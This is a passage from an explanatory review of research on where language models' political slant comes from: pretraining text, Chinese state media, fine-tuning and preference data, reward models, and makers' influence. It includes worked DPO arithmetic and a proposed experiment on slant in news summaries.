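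The stances in the pretraining sets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's data about as well as they match OLMo 3's own. This fits the idea that models get their lean from web text in general. But none of the three models learned from balanced or right-leaning data, so the study cannot show how a model trained on such data would answer. Ceron and colleagues also note that their correlations do not establish that changing the data would change the model.

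The two studies got different results for fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between this data and the models' answers, while Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96, their highest. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Examples written to teach a model how to answer probably contain little about particular Supreme Court cases, but they contain a good deal about equality.

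### What state media does to a model

To show that training text causes a slant, researchers have to add or remove some of it and check how the model changes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese state media as part of a set of six studies published in *Nature*. Chinese state media suits such research because the government has newspapers print articles from its scripts, and researchers can trace the repeated wording across the web.

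First, they looked for this wording in CulturaX, a public training set with about 189 million Chinese-language web pages. They compared those pages with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A page counted as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with an article. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, around 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

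The companies behind commercial models do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised text from Chinese state media. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web pages, which strongly suggests that the state media text was in their training data.

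In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, with one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. Every version then got the same fine-tuning in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version that had no extra pretraining. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

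The original model, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. Not every change was this large. The 80% figure shows only how often the answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a complete reversal.

The experiment is the best evidence here that training text can cause a slant, since the three versions of the model differed only in what they were trained on. It also shows that a slant from pretraining can survive later fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning is in another language and has no particular political aim. But the state text came at the very end of pretraining, and the text a model is trained on last influences it most. The same articles would probably have less effect if they were scattered through trillions of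 words.

### The same question in two languages

The extra pretraining changed answers in Chinese the most, and it affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, more than answers in languages with other scripts. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, then asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable. The assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

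With a language model as the rater, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of Chinese-language political conversations with ChatGPT, 18.4% were requests to proofread, translate or summarise text, so the difference could reach people who use models for summaries. However, Waight and colleagues did not measure slant in summaries themselves, and working from a source article should limit how far a model can drift.

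The last of the six studies covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so their media probably supply much of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often models' answers about its government were more favorable in the national language than in English. The result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it cannot be due to some languages sounding more positive.

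However, countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and some of their citizens may write favourably about the government because they support it. Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, and base their case on all six together. Its strength is that the experiment shows a cause and the audits find the expected effect.

The models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the results. The researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past, but expect them to try in future.

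These findings apply less directly to the American left and right. There is far more training data in English than in Chinese, and no single body scripts it, so a political group would find it much harder to make its own wording a large share of the English text on a subject. A group might manage this for an obscure subject, such as a local candidate few others have written about.

### Whether the slant comes from pretraining or fine-tuning

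Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version should show when a slant appears, but such comparisons have given different answers. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested four base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, along with fine-tuned models from the same families and two GPT models. They presented 89 political statements in 30 ways each, let the models answer freely and had a classifier decide whether each answer agreed or disagreed. The score for a model is

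bias = (*R* − *L*) / 2

where *R* is the share of right-wing statements it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and *L* is the same for left-wing statements. Negative scores mean a left lean. The base models scored around zero, while the fine-tuned versions in all three families were clearly further left.

This may not show that fine-tuning creates the slant, because a base model can score zero without being neutral. It often does not treat a question as something to answer. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions in a test. A model that disagreed with every statement would have *L* = *R* = −1 in Faulborn and colleagues' formula, and so a bias of exactly zero. In the same paper, the base version of Llama 70B hardly had a position on anything. It gave "yes" an average probability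 of about 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across questions. After fine-tuning, the average was 50% and the standard deviation was 41 points.

Opposite leans can also cancel out. In Faulborn and colleagues' test, the Llama 2 7B base model came out moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion, and far to the right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it continued a sentence on abortion access by calling it "a right, not a privilege". It was imitating the kind of writer who might have begun each sentence that way. The fine-tuned model responded to the political openings with neutral descriptions or arguments for both sides.

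Tam suggests that the left lean of fine-tuned models may come from the tests, because a quiz that demands "agree" or "disagree" prevents a model from giving both sides. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* raises another doubt about quizzes.

A 2026 audit found that six fine-tuned models leaned left by default but moved sharply to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. This shift was eight times as large as the shift to the left for a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that models treat an unidentified questioner as left-wing and give answers that such a person would like. Another is that a model already close to the Democrats has little room to move further left.

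The format of the tests cannot explain everything, because Faulborn and colleagues let the models answer freely in nearly all of their prompts and still found a lean. An older study with open questions found one too. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics and used a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words to score the answers. The table shows how much more positive the answers about Biden were, averaged over the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 models:

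| Question about the policies | Base models | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| What are they? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive effects? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| What are their negative effects? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already showed about 69% of the fine-tuned versions' gap on the neutral question, but only 10% on the question about negative effects. A word count like this is a crude measure of slant, but the policies were the same for both kinds of model, so the increase after fine-tuning is more informative than the size of either gap.

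Potter and colleagues also had the models vote 100 times in a simulated election. The Mixtral base model voted for Biden 47 times and Trump 53 times, while its fine-tuned version chose Biden every time. Qwen's base model already chose Biden every time. The base version of Llama 3 chose Trump 15 times, but only when the prompt listed him first, which suggests that those votes had little to do with politics.

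Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already leaned the same way as fine-tuned ones. OLMo 3's base model took the same side as its later versions on the eight policies, though its stances were weaker and two were not statistically significant. Its stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the main pretraining data, while the next version's had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the supervised fine-tuning data. Ceron and colleagues take the small increase as a sign that pretraining had already set the pattern. However, correlation doesn't measure the overall strength of the stances, so it would stay the same even if fine-tuning doubled them all.

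Ceron and colleagues mainly measured which side a model takes on each policy, while Faulborn and colleagues measured how far and how consistently it leans overall. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. A base model can have a weak left lean that a noisy test averages out to nearly zero. Fine-tuning can then strengthen the lean, or just make the model's answers consistent enough for a test to detect it.

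In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division between training stages in OLMo 3 7B's non-political preferences. They looked for questions that have many good answers but that the model nearly always answers the same way. Asked for a random popular butterfly, for instance, it always chose the monarch. They called such a preference deep if it persisted when they put the question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not. Deep preferences rose from 9.8% of the questions in the base model to 12.6% in the final version, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Nobody has yet shown that political leanings work the same way. If they do, those that persist across many wordings would mostly date from pretraining, and many of those that appear only in one quiz format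 would come from later training.

The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies the associations behind a political lean and often its direction, while fine-tuning changes how strongly and how regularly the lean appears. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the task, since it moved models to the left in Faulborn and colleagues' test but made Llama 3.1's sentence completions more balanced in Tam's. Its effect on news summaries may differ from both, and none of these studies compared a base model's summaries with those of its fine-tuned version.

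Such a comparison would still not show which part of fine-tuning matters. During fine-tuning, a model sees political examples but also learns to follow instructions, adopt a polite tone and decline some requests, and any of these could affect its slant. To isolate the effect of the political examples, researchers have to change only those examples.

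## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

The most direct way to test whether political text can shift a model's leaning is to train the model on openly partisan text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of small models on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then trained them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The leanings carried over into the detectors. This was an early sign that a model's political leaning can affect its work even when nobody asks it for an opinion.

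Later experiments changed only the fine-tuning. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 31,848 short right-leaning texts, and the model moved to the right on four political tests.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) shifted models' political leanings with far less data in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on a single topic, after removing questions that touched on other topics. Both models moved in the intended direction on that topic and on most of the others. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Even 100 examples shifted the models, as did a training set in which only 2% of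 the examples were partisan. GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so its labels may partly reflect its own partisan style, but they agreed well with those of three people and two other models.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, built their training data from posts on Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and on left-leaning Reddit forums. Training on the raw posts did not shift the models' politics well, but it worked much better when another model first turned the posts into questions and answers. They also shifted Llama 3 8B left or right by preference tuning, using fewer than 3,000 pairs of answers for each side. In one right-leaning pair, the question is how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer names Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one names *The New York Times* and the BBC. A model trained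 on such pairs might well pick different outlets when it searches for news, though Agiza and colleagues tested only its opinions.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of partisan data can shift a model's political slant. But developers don't normally train their products on one party's talking points, so it is more useful to know how ordinary fine-tuning data affects that slant.

### Why most preference data hardly changes a model's positions

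In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions repeatedly during fine-tuning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, while a language model wrote nearly all of Alpaca's examples. Neither dataset has a political purpose. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed.

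On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat made a neutral answer 38 percentage points more likely, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca made a neutral answer 1 point more likely and a supportive one 15 points more likely. These shifts match the examples in each dataset that related to the test questions, of which 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

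Alpaca's examples tend to support whatever the topic is, including the death penalty, so these shifts are not simply left-wing or right-wing. Most of the neutral WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues checked were refusals, so the model partly learned to avoid the question. Still, a dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also taught it which positions to take.

Preference tuning came next, with two widely used collections of paired answers. For most topics and methods, it made little difference to the positions the models had after supervised fine-tuning. Exceptions included climate action, where one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

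Bhatia and colleagues put this down to the pairs themselves. In most of them, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same position and differ in length, tone or style. The formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that trains directly on the pairs, shows why this matters. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)] )

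- *w* is the chosen answer (the winner) and *l* is the rejected one (the loser).
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy saved before preference tuning. A ratio above 1 means that training has made the answer more likely.
- β sets how much a change in these ratios counts. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to satisfy the loss, which normally keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
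- σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when this number is close to 1, meaning that training has favoured the chosen answer much more than the rejected one.

Suppose the question is whether the state should cap rents, and the model supports a cap in half of its answers and opposes it in the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the probability of an answer as the probability of its position times the probability of its wording given that position. At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Now imagine that training raises the share of supportive answers to 80% and leaves the wording alone. With β at 0.1, the effect on the loss depends on the pair:

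| Pair | Ratio for chosen answer | Ratio for rejected answer | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers support the cap | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.693 |
| Chosen supports it, rejected opposes it | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.626 |

When both answers support the cap, the loss stays the same if the model becomes more supportive, because both ratios rise equally. Training can then reduce the loss only by changing the model's wording. When the answers disagree, the loss falls as the model becomes more supportive, so training keeps moving it in that direction.

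The same thing shows up in the size of each training step. If *m* is the whole expression inside σ, the push on the model's internal numbers is

β × σ(−*m*) × (∇log π(*w*) − ∇log π(*l*))

where ∇log π is the direction of change that makes an answer more likely. At the start, β × σ(−*m*) is 0.05 for every pair. Only the difference in the last bracket varies, and whatever the two answers have in common cancels out of it.

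In a real model the cancelling is imperfect, because position and wording depend on the same internal numbers. Training a model to sound warmer might also make it more supportive. Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values of β kept their DPO models closer to the starting point, the opposite of what is usually expected. One possible reason is that β also multiplies the gradient at each step, so a small β may not move the model far in a short training run.

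To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on WildChat.

| Method | Rise in support when supportive answers won | Rise in opposition when opposing answers won |
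|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | 15 points | 2 points |
| PPO | 0 points | 8 points |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy and largely stops changing the model once the chosen answer scores far enough above the rejected one. PPO trains the model with scores from a separate reward model and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. PPO doesn't always have so little effect. In another of the tested models, the same kind of data moved answers on climate action 42 points towards opposition.

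How much raters' choices slant news summaries therefore depends largely on which summaries they compare. Choosing the better-written of two summaries of the rent story will barely affect slant if both include the same facts. But if one gives the tenants' version and the other the builders', even a mild preference shared among raters will consistently push the model toward one side. Nobody outside the companies knows how often their raters compare summaries that differ in this way.

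### Reward models that prefer left-leaning statements

A reward model can favour one side even if nobody intended it to. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

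Those models had learned from people's general preferences, which could include political ones. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used base models of three sizes from the Pythia family and four sets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 still scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

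Political content in the facts is an unlikely cause of the bias. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They also considered style, because if false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a model might learn to give both lower scores. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar bias for the everyday facts, so style may explain that result. For the other three datasets, the simple model did not match the pattern.

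The results by topic don't fit very well with the idea that the left-leaning statements were just more accurate. Across the 12 truth-trained models, right-leaning statements scored 0.23 lower than left-leaning ones on labour unions but only 0.07 lower on climate change, where facts play a larger part in the dispute. On the death penalty and taxes, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

Pretraining seems a more likely source of the bias. Ceron and colleagues counted about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the text Pythia learned from. If much of the careful, factual-sounding writing in that text leans left, a model that learns to reward factual-sounding statements could reward left-leaning ones too. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left. Because a base model gives no reward scores, there is no earlier score to show how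 much of the bias came from the truth training. Researchers could test the role of truth by training the same models to reward false statements. If the models still preferred the left-leaning statements, truth would have little to do with the bias.

A reward model's political bias matters only when the answers it scores differ politically. This can happen in preference tuning with PPO, because the reward model scores whatever the main model writes. That may partly explain why climate action was one of the exceptions in Bhatia and colleagues' results, since the three open reward models also leaned strongly left on that topic. But SimPO, which uses no reward model, moved answers on climate even further, so the preference data must also have played a part.

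### Two hundred answers about economics

Chen and colleagues trained their models on answers written to be partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether sober, defensible text could have the same effect. They used a model to write three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer focuses on how taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-leaning one focuses on how wealth is concentrated at the top, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked each copy about topics the fine-tuning had not covered.

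A model judge scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each prompt *p*, the shift is

Δ(*p*) = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

so a negative number means a move to the right. Graham and colleagues averaged these shifts within each topic. They also compared fine-tuning with prompting, in which the original GPT-4.1 saw five of the training examples and an instruction to keep to the same perspective and values on all topics.

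| Topic | Right-leaning data: fine-tuned | Right-leaning data: prompted | Left-leaning data: fine-tuned | Left-leaning data: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of ten topics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

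Fine-tuning on either side's answers shifted the model on all ten topics. Prompting with the left-leaning examples had about three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning, while the effects of prompting with the right-leaning ones averaged out to almost nothing. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few left-leaning examples may only reinforce that tendency. The comparison also slightly favors fine-tuning, which used 200 examples, while prompting used five.

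The fine-tuned models were sometimes much more extreme than their training data. On eight open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the original model never gave an answer the judge considered extreme. The model trained on right-leaning economics data gave such answers 28% of the time. A model trained on 100 short answers about music, in the voice of someone who prefers country to hip-hop, gave them 51% of the time.

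Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers everything as that person. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from Congress to find a possible mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic language. Given one text from each party, it ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activity along this direction while the model was writing changed the politics of its output. If fine-tuning on economics shifts activity along a direction like this, the model's answers on other topics would shift too, though Tam did not test fine-tuning.

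Several checks support the main result. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, so the judge wasn't just reacting to a new writing style. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, which need no judge, the original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Right-leaning training cut this gap to 0.008 and left-leaning training raised it to 0.072. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 12B but was smaller, at −0.04 and +0.09.

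The balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the model's starting point. Another reading is that the model learned to be balanced. Gemma's scores fit this reading, because its average fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after balanced training, which is a move to the right but also towards the middle of the scale. But this can't fully explain the results, because on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the balanced GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 for extremity, the same as the right-leaning version and well above the original's 0.09. Tone also seems to matter, because the average shift to the right fell below 0.02 when Graham and colleagues rewrote the balanced answers in an ordinary chatbot style.

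These results matter most for companies that adapt a model with a small dataset of their own. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace answers in the voice of a human resources consultant who cares about diversity and inclusion. The model moved left 90% as far as it did when fine-tuned on the left-leaning economics answers. A news app that fine-tuned a model on a few hundred in-house examples could change the model's politics in the same way without anyone noticing.

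These results are weaker evidence about the large developers, whose fine-tuning data is far bigger and more varied. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones about programming and everyday tasks, the left-leaning shift halved and the right-leaning shift nearly disappeared. But Chen and colleagues still found an effect when only 2% of the examples were partisan. A similar share of the documents in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, about 2.6%, lean left or right, mostly left. Many of those documents seem to be about equality and harmful requests, though, so they are probably less strongly partisan than the answers GPT-4 wrote for Chen and colleagues.

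Graham and colleagues also note that they chose the test topics by hand, that the model judge may have its own slant, and that they tried only supervised fine-tuning. They did not test summaries.

### Training on summaries changes political test scores

Fine-tuning a model on data with no political content can still change its score on a political quiz. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. For summarisation, the neutral dataset had summaries of scientific papers and the political one had summaries of political news. They then gave the models the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz that places people on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They repeated the quiz with ten wordings of the instructions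 and several text-generation settings.

Fine-tuning changed the models' scores, but the political datasets did not change them more reliably than the neutral ones. Mistral 7B moved 4.3 points on the economic scale after being fine-tuned to summarise scientific papers, compared with 2.4 points for political news. Falcon's economic score hardly moved after fine-tuning on the scientific summaries.

Scientific papers are unlikely to be more political than political news. Kamal and colleagues see the result as a reason to distrust the quiz, since people don't change their political views after reading mathematical formulas. Training on a narrow task could, for example, make a model more likely to choose "agree" whatever the statement is, and the quiz would score that habit as a political position. So a change in a model's quiz score after fine-tuning may not reflect a change in its politics. The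 experiments by Chen, Graham and their colleagues are stronger evidence of political change, because the shifts matched the political direction of the data and also appeared in freely written answers.

Kamal and colleagues had models that could summarise political news, and they knew how each model's test scores had changed. They checked the summaries for quality but not for slant.

### Whether the shifts reach summaries

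No published experiment appears to have changed the political content of a model's fine-tuning data and then measured the slant of its news summaries, though a few have come close.

The nearest one used tweets. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, fine-tuned nine older models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families on groups of tweets about politics and COVID-19, each with a matching summary. They then had the models summarise sets of left-leaning and right-leaning political tweets. A classifier labelled each statement in the summary, and the measure of bias compares the mix of opinions in the tweets with the mix in the summary:

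bias = [(*L* − *R*) in the tweets − (*L* − *R*) in the summary] / 2

*L* and *R* are the left-leaning and right-leaning shares. If 70% of the tweets lean left and 30% lean right, but the summary is evenly split, the bias is (0.4 − 0) / 2 = 0.2. A positive value means the summary favours the right more than its sources do.

Most of the models had some bias before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning them to summarise tweets increased it. Updating only a small part of the model caused less bias than updating all of it, as long as the training data covered a good range of topics. So fine-tuning can change the political balance of summaries as well as opinions. However, Huang and colleagues varied the training method but did not compare left-leaning with right-leaning training data. Their models are also far weaker than current ones, and a set of tweets has no single author whose emphasis a summary should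 keep.

Partisan training also affects text other than answers to political questions. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) describes models trained on tweets by American partisans, which then wrote sentences about their own group and about outsiders. After training, the sentences about outsiders were almost seven times as likely to be negative. The shift was slight when the researchers removed negative tweets about outsiders from the training data, which is good evidence that those tweets caused most of the hostility. However, these models were writing freely, while a model that summarises an article has to work with the article's facts.

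That is the main reason to expect smaller effects in summaries. A model that leans against rent caps can't easily omit that the senate voted for one, but it still has to choose between the $640 saving and the 8% drop in new homes, and between the phrases "protect tenants" and "government limits on rent". In the earlier experiment with social media posts, a model's stated opinion accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in how it shifted the posts' stance. The link is probably no stronger for news articles, which give a model more facts to stick to.

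Example summaries in the fine-tuning data may matter more than opinions, because they directly teach the model to summarize. In the test on BBC articles, training on human-written summaries reduced framing, though the test did not measure left-right slant.

An experiment to settle the question could go like this:

1. Fine-tune several copies of one open model. Some copies get left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, others get left-leaning or right-leaning example summaries, and the rest get balanced versions of each. Vijay and colleagues have released left-leaning, right-leaning and default summaries of their 20,344 articles, which could supply the examples.
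2. Mix the political examples with ordinary ones, so that they make up 1%, 2% or 10% of the data, and repeat each training run several times to allow for chance.
3. Have every copy summarise the same new articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, with no political instruction and on topics that did not come up in training.
4. List the facts in each article that help either side before reading any summaries, then count how often each copy keeps them.
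5. Ask people from both sides to compare the summaries without knowing which copy wrote them, and separately test each copy's opinions on the same topics.

Suppose the copy with left-leaning training mentions the $640 saving in 85% of its summaries of the rent story and the drop in new homes in 55%, a gap of 30 points in favour of the cap. Suppose the copy with right-leaning training mentions the saving in 65% and the drop in 75%, a gap of 10 points against the cap. The 40-point difference must come from the training, because both copies summarised the same article. Comparing each with the balanced copy would show which had moved further. Counting facts also avoids relying on a model judge.

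If the copies' opinions changed but their summaries didn't, the many studies of chatbots' opinions would be a poor guide to how chatbots summarise news. If only the copies trained on slanted example summaries changed, developers would know to check that part of their data first. The training would take little computing, since Graham and colleagues fine-tuned 16 versions of Gemma 3 12B in about 1.3 hours on a single chip.

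## Whether models share the views of their makers

If a few hundred examples can change a model's politics, the company that trains the model could pass on its own politics, on purpose or by accident. After comparing 19 models, Buyl and colleagues concluded that models do reflect the ideology of their creators to some extent. This could happen in several ways:

- Engineers and managers build their own views into the model.
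- The people who write or rate the fine-tuning data pass on their views, which the company may not share.
- The training data contains a lot of text in the home country's language, and the model picks up the attitudes in it.
- The law forbids certain answers.
- The owner orders a change.

A Chinese company's model might praise the Chinese government because the company's staff admire the government, because the law gives them no choice, or because most of the Chinese text in its training data praises the government too. The model reflects its maker's views only in the first case.

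### How 19 models described political figures

Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. One request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the contractor who leaked details of American surveillance. They then showed the same model its description in a new conversation, presented it as someone else's work, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral.

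This task is closer to summarising the news than a political quiz is, because the model has to choose which facts to include and how to word them, without being asked for an opinion. A description of Snowden can start with the surveillance he exposed or the laws he broke, much as a summary of the rent story can start with the tenants or the builders. But the model works from memory rather than from a source article, so models probably differ more on this task than when summarising the same article.

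Buyl and colleagues used 61 tags to mark the causes each person supported or opposed, then averaged the ratings for each tag. Western models were relatively positive about people linked with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries were relatively negative about the same people and differed most from the rest. American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese also differed widely. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

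Some of these regional differences come from the language of the prompts. The three Russian models answered only in Russian and English, so Russian prompts account for half of their averages, compared with about 12% for the Western models. The prompt language changed the ratings, and Buyl and colleagues say they could not fully separate its effect from that of the model's origin.

Comparing American models in English avoids this problem. Google's Gemini was more positive about people linked with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more positive about people linked with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. This fits the two companies' reputations, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to Grok, and Meta's was close to Gemini. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has advertised Grok as the chatbot least compromised by liberal dogma, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement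 Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. If owners' views explained the differences, OpenAI's model should not have been among the closest to Grok.

The Chinese models also differed from each other. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people linked with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to people linked with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, the models differ because the companies want different customers, regardless of what their managers believe.

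Each model rated its own descriptions, so a low score could mean either that it wrote a hostile description or that it rated a neutral one as hostile. Having a single model rate all the descriptions would have shown which. The models are also very old by now. Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 1.5 and others in November and December 2024.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody measured the makers' views. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports an interview in which Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, says the models match "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views. De Bie adds that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter because so many people use the models.

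### Newer models on Swedish issues

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models before Sweden's election of September 2026. Six models wrote about 107 proposals, most of them from popular Swedish voting guides. The 77 writing tasks included essays, social media posts, news articles and summaries. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one in favour of the proposal and one against it, which produced 148,302 responses in total.

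Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against), and a model's position on a proposal is the average for its neutrally worded requests. For example, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 responses about introducing a third legal gender. Eleven scored +2, one +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2, while three were refusals, which don't count. Its position is therefore

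(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
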